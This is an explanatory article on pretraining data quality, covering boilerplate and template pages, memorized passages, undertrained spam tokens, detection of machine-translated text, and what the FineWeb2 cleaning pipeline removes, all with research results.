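Yu and colleagues also measured what happens if developers leave the boilerplate in. They pretrained two models, one on the corpus with boilerplate and one on the corpus without it. Both had 1.4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and were trained on 28.8 billion tokens. They then took 22 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model trained without boilerplate scored 0.273 and the other scored 0.228, which is 16.6% lower. The model trained with boilerplate also scored lower on world knowledge, at 0.206 compared with 0.250, but the two hardly differed on symbolic problem-solving.

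This is a large effect, but it may arise only because the boilerplate took up training that would otherwise have gone to articles. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the second spent almost half its training on menus and footers. It went through its corpus about twice, while the other model went through its shorter corpus almost four times, so it trained on each article about half as often. The experiment can't show whether boilerplate does any further harm. That question matters mainly to developers who can afford to train for longer to make up for the boilerplate.

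Removing the last few percent of bad lines has a much smaller effect. Henriksson and colleagues trained a small model with 124 million parameters on FineWeb text and on two filtered versions, which left out the worst 8% and 25% of lines, and repeated each run five times. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description, the models trained on either filtered version scored about 0.31, slightly above those trained on the unfiltered text. Guessing would score 0.25. The models trained on filtered text reached the best score of the models trained on unfiltered text with 32% less training.

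That is a real saving, but it comes from one test with a very small model. The filter removed references and badly written sentences as well as boilerplate, and there was no comparison with removing lines at random. Together, the two experiments suggest that ordinary text extraction brings most of the benefit.

### Sentences that models copy

Template text can also show up in what a model writes. The classic evidence is from 2021, when Lee and colleagues found a 61-word English passage repeated 61,036 times in C4. The passage is about wedding design and includes the words "follow the current trends in the field of that make you more inspired". A word seems to be missing after "field of", as if a blank in a template had been left unfilled.

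"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, one with near-copies of whole documents removed and the other with repeated passages of at least 50 tokens removed. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.93% of the tokens from the model trained on the original C4 were in passages of 50 or more tokens copied exactly from the training data, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the models trained on the deduplicated versions. After a second pass, the shares were 1.57%, 0.26% and 0.17%. Deduplication therefore reduced copying by a factor of ten or more after one pass and six to nine after two.

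Copying was much more common when the prompt was the beginning of a text that had near-copies in the training data. Given such prompts, the model trained on the original corpus continued with nearly the same text more than 40% of the time. Deduplication reduced copying without making the models worse at predicting other text, and sometimes made them better.

Repeated text also makes a model look better than it is. Researchers measure perplexity on text kept out of the training data, but 4.6% of the documents C4 sets aside for this purpose had a near-copy in the training data. The wedding passage appeared 61 times in the set-aside documents, so a model that memorized it during training gets a better score.

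Deduplication has since become a standard step, so these rates are a poor guide to how much current models copy. Newer work has looked at a looser kind of copying, where the model keeps the form of a text and changes the details. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) gave OLMo-7B, an open model, the beginnings of some of the most repeated passages in its training data. The model continued the passage word for word in 5.3% of cases. In 6.4%, it at least produced the same sequence of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun.

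One of their examples is clearly a template-generated page, which gives the average industrial rent in a place called Peterson as $5.94 per square foot per year. The model wrote the same sentence with a rent of $13.92. It had learned the template but not the data, so someone who asked about rents in Peterson would get a wrong number stated as fact. However, this is a single example, and the researchers deliberately started from passages that appear very often in the training data.

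In their better-known work on ordinary model output, Shaib and colleagues call a sequence of parts of speech a template if it recurs in a set of texts. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow the same template. This is much broader than template text, because people use such patterns in all kinds of writing. In summaries of film reviews, 95% of the models' texts contained a frequent pattern of six parts of speech, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. The figures were much closer for medical reviews (88.3% and 83.3%), where people also follow a formula.

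About 75% of OLMo's patterns were among the 50,000 most common ones in a sample of its pretraining data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences. The model had already learned them by its first saved version, after 4 billion tokens, so they seem to come from pretraining rather than from the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. But this doesn't show that template-generated pages cause them. The researchers chose these patterns because they were frequent in the model's English, and such patterns are likely to be frequent in any large English corpus.

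### Spam that turns into tokens

Repeated text can do damage even before pretraining starts, when developers build the model's vocabulary (its list of tokens) from a sample of text. The usual method starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighboring tokens into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Any string that appears often enough gets its own token, even if it's a username or an advert. If that string is rare in the pretraining data, for instance because a filter has removed the spam, the model learns almost nothing about its token.

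Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such tokens in every model they tested. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the lists for tokens that hardly ever appear in training have a recognizable pattern. They used this pattern to pick the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, then prompted the model to repeat those tokens. They counted a token as badly trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. Typically, 0.1 to 1% of the whole vocabulary met this criterion. Such tokens can make a model produce nonsense or claim that the user wrote something else.

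The best-known one is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. Others come from program code, and a few look like text left over from web page templates. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "embedreportprint", which is probably three button labels run together. Google's Gemma models have badly trained tokens for "stock photos" in several languages. A single document can be enough to create such tokens. Several long ones in the code model StarCoder2 come from one file that demonstrates how long a Java variable name can be.

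The problem seems to depend on how well the vocabulary fits the training data. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 badly trained tokens in GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary was built from its pretraining dataset. OLMo reused that vocabulary with different training data and had 178. The two models also differ in other ways, but GPT-2's vocabulary shows the same pattern. GPT-2 can handle "SolidGoldMagikarp", while GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's vocabulary, can't.

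Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and still used for GPT-5 in August 2025. A panel of six experts classified 773 of its more than 1,600 tokens of three or more Chinese characters (46.6%) as polluted. Online gambling accounted for 459 and pornography for 219, which together make up 41% of these long Chinese tokens. The definition of pollution was broad, and the other polluted tokens included ordinary phrases like "watch online" and "free video". A detector that the researchers trained on the panel's labels flagged 17 tokens in DeepSeek's vocabulary (0.17%) and 48 in that of Alibaba's Qwen models (1%).

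They then asked several models to explain or repeat these tokens and some normal Chinese ones:

| Model | Explains normal tokens | Explains polluted tokens | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (older vocabulary) | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |

GPT-4-turbo's vocabulary has none of these tokens, so it splits the same phrases into several shorter tokens. It too was worse at explaining the polluted phrases than other phrases, so some of the drop comes from the phrases being obscure. But it repeated all of them perfectly, so the newer models' failure to repeat a phrase that is in the prompt must have something to do with the tokens.

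It's less clear what went wrong in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phrases are common in the pretraining data but absent from the later stages, where a model learns to follow instructions. This would explain why GPT-4o often answers one gambling phrase with another. They also found a plausible source of the phrases in mC4, the multilingual corpus that contained the Yiddish casino pages. One Chinese news page in mC4 has normal text in the middle and spam at the top and bottom, where menus and footers usually are. One gambling phrase appears 67 times. But only OpenAI can check what was in its training data.

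They also estimated how much spam a corpus contains from the vocabulary alone. Strings that appear more often tend to get their tokens earlier, so a token's position roughly indicates its frequency. For the Chinese part of mC4, they estimated that 3.13% of the text was polluted, but found 2.14% when they checked the corpus itself. They used the same method to estimate that pages related to a single Japanese pornographic actress make up around 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. That figure is only a rough guess, since the method overestimated the pollution in mC4 by almost half.

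### Facts that appear only once

Template-generated pages contain many facts that nobody needs, such as the number of plumbers in a small town. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether such facts make it harder for a model to store useful ones. They invented people and wrote short biographies of them from sentence templates, with a birth date, a birthplace, a university and so on. Because they had made up every fact, they could calculate how much information a model had stored. Without any junk, models stored about 2 bits per parameter if they saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if they saw it 100 times. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.)

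Then they added junk until it made up seven-eighths of the tokens. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, so each appeared only about once, if at all. They trained for eight times as long, so each useful biography still appeared 100 times. In another version, the junk covered only 1,000 people, whose biographies each appeared thousands of times.

| Junk | Times the model saw each useful biography | Useful knowledge stored, compared with no junk and 100 times |
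|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | up to 20 times less |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times less |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times less |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
| 1,000 people | 100 | the same |
| 100 million people, with a marker before each useful biography | 100 | 2 times less |
| 100 million people, with a marker before each useful biography | 300 | the same |

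The one-off facts themselves interfered with learning. The model saw the useful text just as often as before, so wasted space can't explain this result, though it might explain the one from Yu and colleagues. Highly repetitive junk didn't interfere, probably because the model soon memorizes it and then has little left to learn from it. The marker helps because the model can learn that the text after it is worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a site's name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of each document would work the same way.

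The experiment doesn't show that templates themselves are harmful, because all the biographies came from templates, including the useful ones. On a template-generated page, the fixed sentences resemble the harmless junk, while the names and numbers in the blanks resemble the harmful junk. A cookie notice is all fixed sentences, so it should do little harm to a model's knowledge beyond taking up space in the training data.

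The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because the twentyfold loss is unlikely to carry over to real training. The models were fairly small, and the loss shrank quickly with more training. The facts were also completely random, whereas facts on real pages are partly predictable. A small town, for example, rarely has 400 plumbers.

### Repetition that helps

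If you give a language model a few examples of a task in a prompt, it can often do the next one without further training. This is called in-context learning, and it's surprising because web pages rarely contain lists of solved exercises. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suspected that the ability comes from parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in an ordinary document that follow the same pattern. For example, a medical article might mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "infant mortality in 2013".

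To find these pairs, they trained a small model for one step on an earlier phrase and checked whether it got better at predicting a later one. If it did, the two phrases probably followed the same pattern. They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one, which broke the pattern. They continued pretraining four GPT-2 models on the altered text and, for comparison, on text with the same number of tokens replaced at random places.

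They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as turning "fly" into "flew" or copying a list of words, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt, and measured accuracy in percentage points above guessing. Breaking parallel structures reduced accuracy by 51% on average, compared with about 2% for random replacements. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 17.3 points to 5.1, and the largest model's from 38.7 to 24.0. Exact repetition explains only part of the drop, since accuracy still fell by 38% when they left repeated phrases alone and broke only the other parallel structures.

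The models had lost the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, but after a little training on each task, they did about as well as the models from the comparison group.

However, the experiment probably overstates how much a model would lose if its training data simply had fewer parallel structures. The random tokens taught the models that patterns tend to break off, which is worse than not seeing the patterns at all. The largest model also had only 1.6 billion parameters. Parallel structures are common in good prose, so the result doesn't justify keeping template text such as cookie notices.

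It does help explain why repetition can be useful within a window and harmful across documents. When a model predicts a token, it can use the preceding text in the same window, which was 1,024 tokens long in this experiment. If a pattern has already appeared there, the model can use the earlier copy to continue it, and training strengthens this general skill. If the earlier copy was in a different document, the model can predict the repeated text only from what is stored in its parameters. Training then strengthens its memory of that exact text, which is how a model ends up reciting a passage about wedding design.

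The experiments with biographies show that repetition across documents is still necessary for learning facts, but it works best when the wording changes. In earlier work that Allen-Zhu and Li cite, each person's biography had exactly the same wording every time it appeared in the training data. The models could complete the biographies but could answer almost no questions about the people in them.

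Forty separate pages like the one about the 14 plumbers in Ludlow give a model the same sentence to memorize forty times, with forty numbers that appear nowhere else. If one page listed the plumbers in all forty towns, the model would get forty chances to practice continuing a pattern. If these experiments carry over to real pages, the list is useful training text and the separate pages are mostly harmful. Deduplicating whole documents can remove the separate pages and keep the list.

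## How machine-translated text is detected

Software can tell translated text from native text more than 99% of the time if the passage is long and similar to the text it was trained on. Many web pages are shorter and less predictable, and their translations come from systems that weren't represented in that training text. Accuracy can then drop so far that a filter removes more native text than translations.

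A detector's recall is the share of translations that it finds. Its false alarm rate is the share of other texts that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged texts that are translations, and it depends on how common translations are in the corpus.

### Counting small words

The simplest detectors count function words, such as "the", "also" and "therefore". These words say little about a text's subject, so a detector that sees nothing else has to rely on style. Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, cut speeches from the European Parliament into passages of about 2,000 words. Half were original English, and half were translations from five other languages. They measured how often each of 300 function words occurred in a passage and gave these frequencies, $f_1$ to $f_{300}$, to a linear classifier. It multiplies each frequency by a weight, adds up the results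 and turns the sum into a probability:

$$s = b + \sum_{j=1}^{300} w_j f_j, \qquad P(\text{translated}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Training sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ so that translations get high probabilities and original texts get low ones. The word "therefore" was almost twice as common in the translations as in the original texts, and "he" was less than half as common. The classifier correctly labeled 96.7% of the passages left out of training.

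This method needs long passages because most function words are rare. In 2,000 words, a doubled rate of "therefore" shows up in the count, but most sentences don't contain the word.

*A new approach to the study of translationese* (Baroni and Bernardini, 2006) reports a similar result for Italian articles about geopolitics. The classifiers reached 86.7% accuracy, with 83.3% recall and 89.3% precision. Ten people who tried the same task, five of them professional translators, did much worse on average. An audit that relies on a reader's impression can therefore miss a lot of translated text.

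Sequences of parts of speech work even better than function words, as Volansky's 98% showed. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of clue in a classifier trained only on native text and human translations, so that it wouldn't learn patterns specific to one translation system. Accuracy was above 99% in English, German, Spanish and Greek, on parliamentary passages of about 2,000 tokens. In Pashto it was 87.5%, with only 800 training passages of ten sentences each. The native Pashto examples came from Wikipedia, so some of them may have been translations themselves.

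These detectors also depend on which languages the translations came from, as Koppel and Ordan's weak results with Finnish showed. The word "me" was rarer in translations from Finnish than in original English, but more common in translations from German. Accuracy was still 84.5 to 91.5% when they trained on translations from one of French, Italian and Spanish and tested on another. When either the training or the test language was Finnish, accuracy rose above 80% once they used only the 20 words that worked best across all five languages. A detector for web text needs training data translated from a similar mixture of languages.

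### Neural classifiers and their shortcuts

Newer detectors start with an encoder, a language model that turns a whole text into a list of numbers. Researchers train it further on labeled examples to output the right label, without choosing features by hand. This helps most with short texts. In *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification*, Pylypenko, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on parliamentary paragraphs of about 80 tokens. In single languages, the encoder BERT reached 88 to 94% accuracy, compared with 65 to 76% for a classifier with 108 hand-made features.

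BERT also does worse on translations from source languages missing from its training data. It scored 64.7% on English translated from German after training on English translated from Spanish, and 87.3% after training on translations from both languages.

It's also harder to know what an encoder has learned. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2023) describes evidence that BERT-based detectors rely partly on a text's topic. Parliamentary speeches contain other shortcuts. "Ladies and gentlemen" is more common in translated speeches, probably more because of how members address each other in different countries than because of translation.

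To estimate how accurately a detector could classify texts by topic alone, Borah and colleagues sort the texts into topics without looking at the labels. They then give each topic the label that most of its texts have and calculate the percentage of texts this classifies correctly. If that figure is 70%, a detector with 75% accuracy may have learned very little about translation. The risk is greater on the web, where software translates a lot of casino pages and health tips, so a detector trained on such pages could learn to flag text about casinos whether or not it is translated.

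A corpus builder mainly wants to separate native text from machine translations. In *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to sort English articles into eight classes, including human-written text, text from a language model and machine translations from four languages. They scored it by how well it ranked the members of each class above everything else, with 100 as a perfect score and about 12.5 as chance. The detector scored 98 on New York Times articles processed by the same language model as the training data, but between 42 and 77 when four other language models were used. It scored 64 on articles from other news outlets processed by the original model. A good result on familiar data may therefore not carry over to other text. The scores also cover all eight classes, so they don't show how often the detector mistook a translation for native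 text.

### Comparing two models' predictions

Another approach gives a text a score for how translated it sounds, instead of a yes or no. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, trained two copies of a small language model on Chinese translations of the same English passages. One copy learned from very literal translations and the other from idiomatic ones. For a source text $x$ and its translation $y$, the index is

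$$\text{T-index}(y \mid x) = \log P_{\text{literal}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{idiomatic}}(y \mid x).$$

The index is high when the model trained on literal translations assigns the text a much higher probability than the other model does. An unusual subject makes the text harder to predict for both models, so its effect should largely cancel out.

A single model can give the wrong answer. The copy trained on idiomatic translations still found the literal ones more likely.

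After training on 1,000 pairs of translations from *Oliver Twist*, the index separated literal from idiomatic translations of other passages in the novel with 95.8% accuracy. It did nearly as well on other genres and on translations by a different model (90.5 to 95.2%), but its accuracy fell to about 80% in German and French. These figures somewhat overstate how well the index works, because Liu and colleagues chose the best cutoff for each test set and the translating model had instructions to be especially literal or idiomatic. On ordinary machine translations, the index's correlation with readers' ratings was at most 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

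The index isn't ready for cleaning a corpus, because it needs the source text, which web pages rarely include. It also compares translations with each other rather than with native text. Liu and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Markus Freitag and others that comes closer, since it compares a model of natural text with a model of translated text.

### Round trips and clues outside the text

A detector can also translate a text into another language and back, then measure how much the wording has changed. Machine-translated text should change less, because a translation system tends to produce the same phrases again. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, credit this method to a 2021 paper by Hoang-Quoc Nguyen-Son and colleagues, who wanted a detector that would work better on unfamiliar translation systems. Most tests have used languages with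 plenty of data. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each document needs at least two new translations, which would mean ten billion for a corpus the size of FineWeb2.

Clues outside the text take much less work to check. They include the language codes in web addresses that exposed the Yiddish casino pages, the traces that translation plug-ins leave in a page's code, and multi-way parallelism. These clues don't depend on wording, so they work even on fluent translations, but they can also flag native text, such as the Yiddish *Forward* or the original of a translated article. Developers have to look for plug-in traces before extracting the text, because extraction discards the page's code.

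### Can a detector tell machine translation from human translation?

Yemanberhan and colleagues compared prompted chatbots with trained encoders at detecting machine translation in English, Spanish, Afrikaans and Swahili. The texts came from EU law, medicine and conversation, and from a general benchmark for Afrikaans and Swahili. Each detector classified translations as human or machine-produced without access to the source text.

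Seven systems supplied the machine translations. Four were open models (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and NLLB-200), whose output was also used to train the encoders. Translations from the other three, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, appeared only in the English and Spanish tests. These three models also served as the prompted detectors.

The encoders were trained on 110,000 sentences from EU law for English and Spanish, but on only 3,000 sentences per language for Afrikaans and Swahili. The table gives the range of results across models and types of text. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on human translations and the accuracy on machine translations, so guessing gives 0.50.

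| Language | Prompted models: machine translations caught | Prompted models: human translations flagged | Encoders: balanced accuracy on sentences | Encoders: balanced accuracy on passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14–30% | 10–32% | 0.51–0.71 | 0.66–0.86 |
| Spanish | 56–60% | 12–21% | 0.64–0.67 | 0.69–0.80 |
| Afrikaans | 23–33% | 18–22% | 0.64–0.75 | 0.80–0.97 |
| Swahili | 14–46% | 17–27% | 0.55–0.66 | 0.62–0.84 |

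The prompted models labeled most human translations correctly, but in English this was largely because they called almost everything human. On EU law, all three flagged human translations as machine-translated more often than they flagged actual machine translations (32% versus 16% for Gemini). Including six labeled examples in the prompt didn't reliably help, and in Spanish it cut recall to between 25 and 41%. The three models date from 2025. Newer models may be better detectors, but they probably also produce translations that are harder to detect.

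The encoders did better on passages of up to 300 tokens than on single sentences, except for one encoder whose score on English legal text fell from 0.71 to 0.66. On English sentences, the encoders caught most machine translations but also flagged 40 to 67% of human translations. On passages, they flagged 19 to 36% of human translations. Encoders trained on EU law had particular trouble with sentences about medicine, where their balanced accuracy in English was no better than guessing.

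Recall was 6 to 12 percentage points lower for the three translation systems that the encoders hadn't seen in training. These systems are probably also better translators, so the drop could come from their quality as well as their unfamiliarity. The high scores in Afrikaans don't show how well the encoders detect unfamiliar systems, because every machine translation there came from a familiar one.

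### Better translations are harder to catch, but not for every detector

To see how much quality matters, Yemanberhan and colleagues rated each machine translation with COMET, a program that compares it with the source and a human translation. They then checked how often each detector flagged translations of low, medium and high quality:

| Detector | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality |
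|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models with six examples | 45–46% | 24–25% | 15–17% |
| mDeBERTa, sentences | 73% | 74% | 76% |
| XLM-R, sentences | 70% | 69% | 74% |
| mDeBERTa, passages | 88% | 74% | 55% |
| XLM-R, passages | 82% | 80% | 83% |

The prompted models seem to rely on clumsy writing to identify machine translation, so they miss most good translations. Quality hardly affects detection by the two encoders (mDeBERTa and XLM-R) on single sentences, which suggests that they use other traces. Since they too lost 9 to 11 points of recall on the new systems, unfamiliarity with those systems' output is probably a large part of the problem. On passages, only mDeBERTa becomes sensitive to quality, for reasons that aren't clear.

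The main limit of these experiments for corpus cleaning is that every text is a translation. A corpus builder wants to know whether a page is native text or machine translation. Yemanberhan and colleagues instead tested whether detectors could tell human translations from machine translations, which is probably harder. Human translations share many features with machine translations, such as extra connecting words and traces of the source language, so a detector can't use those features to tell the two apart. Yemanberhan and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the "human" translations may be corrected machine output. The false alarm rates could therefore be lower on native text, though they could also be higher on web pages that look nothing like EU law.

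### When most alarms are false

Even a modest false alarm rate can ruin a filter. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false alarm rate and $\pi$ the true share of machine-translated documents, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.30 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, which is close to the best result for a prompted model in English. If a developer runs it on 1,000 documents and deletes everything it flags, the outcome depends heavily on the true share:

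| True share | Machine translations deleted | Other documents deleted | Precision | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 39% | 27% |
| 5% | 15 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 7% | 4.4% |

In both cases, the developer loses a fifth of the good documents and barely changes the share of translations. The loss is worst in a language like Yiddish, where native text is scarce, though about 30% of the pages may be machine translations. English has much more text, but more than nine in ten English deletions could be mistakes.

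Even a much better detector has low precision when translations are rare. On English medical passages, the encoder XLM-R had a recall of 96.5% and a false alarm rate of 24.5%. Its precision would be 63% if 30% of the passages were translations, but only 17% if 5% were. To reach 90% precision at a 5% share, a detector with 90% recall would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5%. The classifiers of Valentini and colleagues come close to this, but only on long passages from the same parliament as their training data.

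A weak detector is more useful when a developer applies it to whole sites instead of single pages. At the rates in the table, it would flag about 150 pages on a 500-page machine-translated site and about 100 on a 500-page native site. Chance alone would usually shift these counts by only about 10, so the two sites would be easy to tell apart. Real sites are harder to tell apart because their pages share a subject and style, so a detector that is wrong about one page is likely to be wrong about many others.

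Clues outside the text, such as a page's web address, can also narrow the search. If 90% of the pages with a suspicious address are machine translations, the same weak detector has a precision of 93% on those pages. Almost all of that precision comes from the address, since flagging every page in the group would already give 90%.

### Whether fluent translations still matter

Better translation makes some detectors less useful, but it probably won't make translations undetectable. Valentini and colleagues' classifiers recognized human translations of parliamentary speeches almost perfectly, so even professional-quality translations can leave traces in a long text. Liu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their index and the usual measures of translation quality, so a translation that scores well can still contain many traces. Short translations are harder to detect because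 they contain fewer traces.

Translations good enough to escape detection might also be harmless to train on. Kunz's experiments with models trained on English translated from 24 languages give this some support. The better the translation system was at a language, the better the resulting model predicted native English text. Translation quality correlated strongly with perplexity, at between −0.80 and −0.86. But a single system made all the translations, and the languages it handled badly often had smaller and probably poorer collections of web text, so better translation might not explain the whole improvement.

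Translation quality didn't predict how well the models judged grammar, however. With enough training data, their grammar judgments depended on how similar the source language's sentence structure was to that of English. A filter that removes only clumsy translations would therefore probably help a model predict native text, but it could leave in fluent translations that teach the model some of another language's grammar.

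## What cleaning pipelines remove and what they let through

Cleaning removes most boilerplate and many near-identical template pages, but most machine-translated pages get through. A typical pipeline checks that a document is in the right language, isn't a copy and looks like normal prose. A translated article usually passes all three checks, and the pipeline has no step for detecting translation.

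Stricter filtering often helps in languages with plenty of text, but in languages with little text it can leave almost nothing to train on, so some developers label doubtful text instead of deleting it.

### FineWeb2, step by step

Penedo and colleagues published the thresholds behind FineWeb2 and trained models to test the main steps, so we can work out what happens to each kind of page. The pipeline begins with a list of blocked web addresses, which is meant to keep out adult sites. The list probably also catches some machine translation, because the translated Yiddish sites in mC4 included pornography, but it won't catch translated pages on other subjects, such as tips for boat owners.

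Next, a tool called Trafilatura extracts the text from the page's code. This is the only step that removes boilerplate from inside a page. Every later step keeps or drops whole documents, so a cookie notice that Trafilatura misses stays in the corpus if the article around it does. Two newer methods, the page-cleaning model of Yu and colleagues and the line filter of Henriksson and colleagues, can cut such text out of a document.

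The language classifier, GlotLID, covers about 1,880 languages and has extra labels for noise such as garbled characters. It gives each document a confidence score, and the pipeline drops documents below a threshold that depends on the language:

$$\text{threshold} = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \text{median} - \sigma\}\}$$

The median and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the confidence scores for that language. The threshold is 0.9 for Russian and only 0.3 for Swahili, where it still removes 64% of the documents. The loss was worthwhile because the average score in a test with small models rose from 8.8 to 10.9, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

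A page with a Swahili heading and a long English menu may fail this step. A machine-translated article should pass easily, and may do better than a native forum post full of slang and English expressions.

### Why some template pages survive deduplication

FineWeb2 uses a method called MinHash to find near-copies. The software lists every run of five consecutive words in a document. The similarity $s$ of two documents is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long, so the software gives each document 112 short fingerprints in 14 groups of eight. It treats two documents as copies if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. A single fingerprint matches with probability $s$, so the chance of catching a pair is

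$$P = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}.$$

This is about 5% for a similarity of 0.5, 56% for 0.7 and 92% for 0.8.

Each changed word breaks up to five of the five-word runs, so a template's chance of being caught depends on how close together its blanks are. A 200-word page with five well-spaced blanks, each filled by one word, has 196 runs, and 171 of them are the same on the next page from the template. The similarity is 171/221, or 0.77, and the software catches such a pair about 85% of the time. The two sentences about the 14 plumbers in Ludlow have a blank every few words. Compared word for word, they share no run with the same sentences about another town, so both versions would stay.

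Deduplication misses copies of a text in other languages. It would probably also miss two Slovak translations of the same article if they came from different translation systems, because small differences in wording break up so many of the matching runs of words.

### Rules that a translation inherits

Penedo and colleagues filter documents with simple rules. A document must have between 50 and 100,000 words, including at least two of the most common words in its language. No more than 10% of its characters may be in repeated lines. They adapt other limits to each language, such as those on average word length and the share of lines that don't end in punctuation.

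Filtering rules remove pages that are mostly menus because their lines are short and lack punctuation. They let through template-generated pages with enough text because they check each page separately and miss sentences repeated across pages. They also let through translated articles because these keep the full sentences and normal paragraphs of the original, even if some idioms no longer make sense.

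Penedo and colleagues based many of the limits on Wikipedia in the language being filtered. For one group of rules, they chose each limit to exclude the most extreme 10% of Wikipedia articles. This works well if people wrote the articles, but in a language where bots or translation software produced most of them, the pipeline treats that text as the norm.

The pipeline had a similar problem with Dagbani, a language with about a million speakers. It initially produced two terabytes of "Dagbani" text, most of which was English and German. The rule about common words should have removed this text, but the list of common Dagbani words was full of English ones because it came from Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had copied English articles to translate later. Once Penedo and colleagues cleaned the list, the rule removed more than 99% of the text.

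Another filter, for small languages whose text is often mislabeled, drops documents that contain none of the words typical of the language. This was too strict for languages like Nigerian Pidgin, so Penedo and colleagues keep a rejected document if its web address contains the language's name, its code or a related ending such as ".ng". Language codes in addresses also revealed the machine-translated Yiddish sites. The exception could therefore let through failed translations, such as a page that is filed under "Yiddish" but still in English. Successful translations pass the filter without the exception because they contain the typical words.

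### What the steps gain

To measure the effect of each step, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. The table shows the models' average scores on the same scale, where guessing scores 0 and the maximum is 100.

| Language | Language identification only | With deduplication | With filtering | With selected repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
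| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

Filtering raised the score in all six languages, by 2.0 points on average. Deduplication added only 0.5 points on average and slightly lowered the score in French and Thai.

The last column comes from putting some of the copies back. Penedo and colleagues noticed that their rules rejected a larger share of the text that occurred only once or extremely often than of the text in between. They therefore repeated documents from the in-between groups up to ten times in training. A template with thousands of near-identical pages gets no extra repetition, but a translated article that a handful of sites have copied could be repeated many times, because this method treats a moderate number of copies as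 a sign of quality.

These scores are weaker evidence about translated text than about quality in general. Penedo and colleagues note that many tests in languages other than English are themselves machine-translated, and such a test may not penalize a model for learning from translations. In Thai, almost the whole gain from filtering came from a translated version of HellaSwag, where the score rose from 10.8 to 14.5. The general knowledge score barely moved, and reading comprehension fell from 17.0 to 16.2. There was only one model per step, so some of this could be chance.

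Audits of the finished text haven't filled the gap. Native speakers checked 2,000 documents in each of three small languages, before and after the filter for typical words. The share in the right language rose from 69% to 95% for Bavarian, from 2% to 27% for Gilaki (spoken in northern Iran), and only from 1.8% to 4.1% for Moroccan Arabic. But the speakers judged only each document's language, so a machine translation into Bavarian would have counted as correct. Šuppa and colleagues did look for other defects in their audit of Slovak, and they found the translated health sites in the finished corpus.

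### Quality classifiers and the languages they skip

Many developers add a quality classifier, a model that scores documents by how much they resemble text the developers consider useful. FineWeb2 has none, but a separate version, FineWeb2-HQ, uses one to select structured, informative text in 20 languages that have plenty of data.

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used both versions to train a family of open Swiss models. The training data has 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of it not in English. For the 20 large languages, they kept the top third of documents by quality score, and later only the top tenth. They applied no quality classifier to the other languages because the amount of text per language drops off so quickly. Instead, they took a random third of that text, and later a random tenth, to keep the languages in proportion.

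A random third of the data has about the same share of machine-translated text as the whole. The languages that probably have the most translated text therefore went into training without additional quality filtering. They also did not go through the toxicity filter, which covers nine languages and removes the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each.

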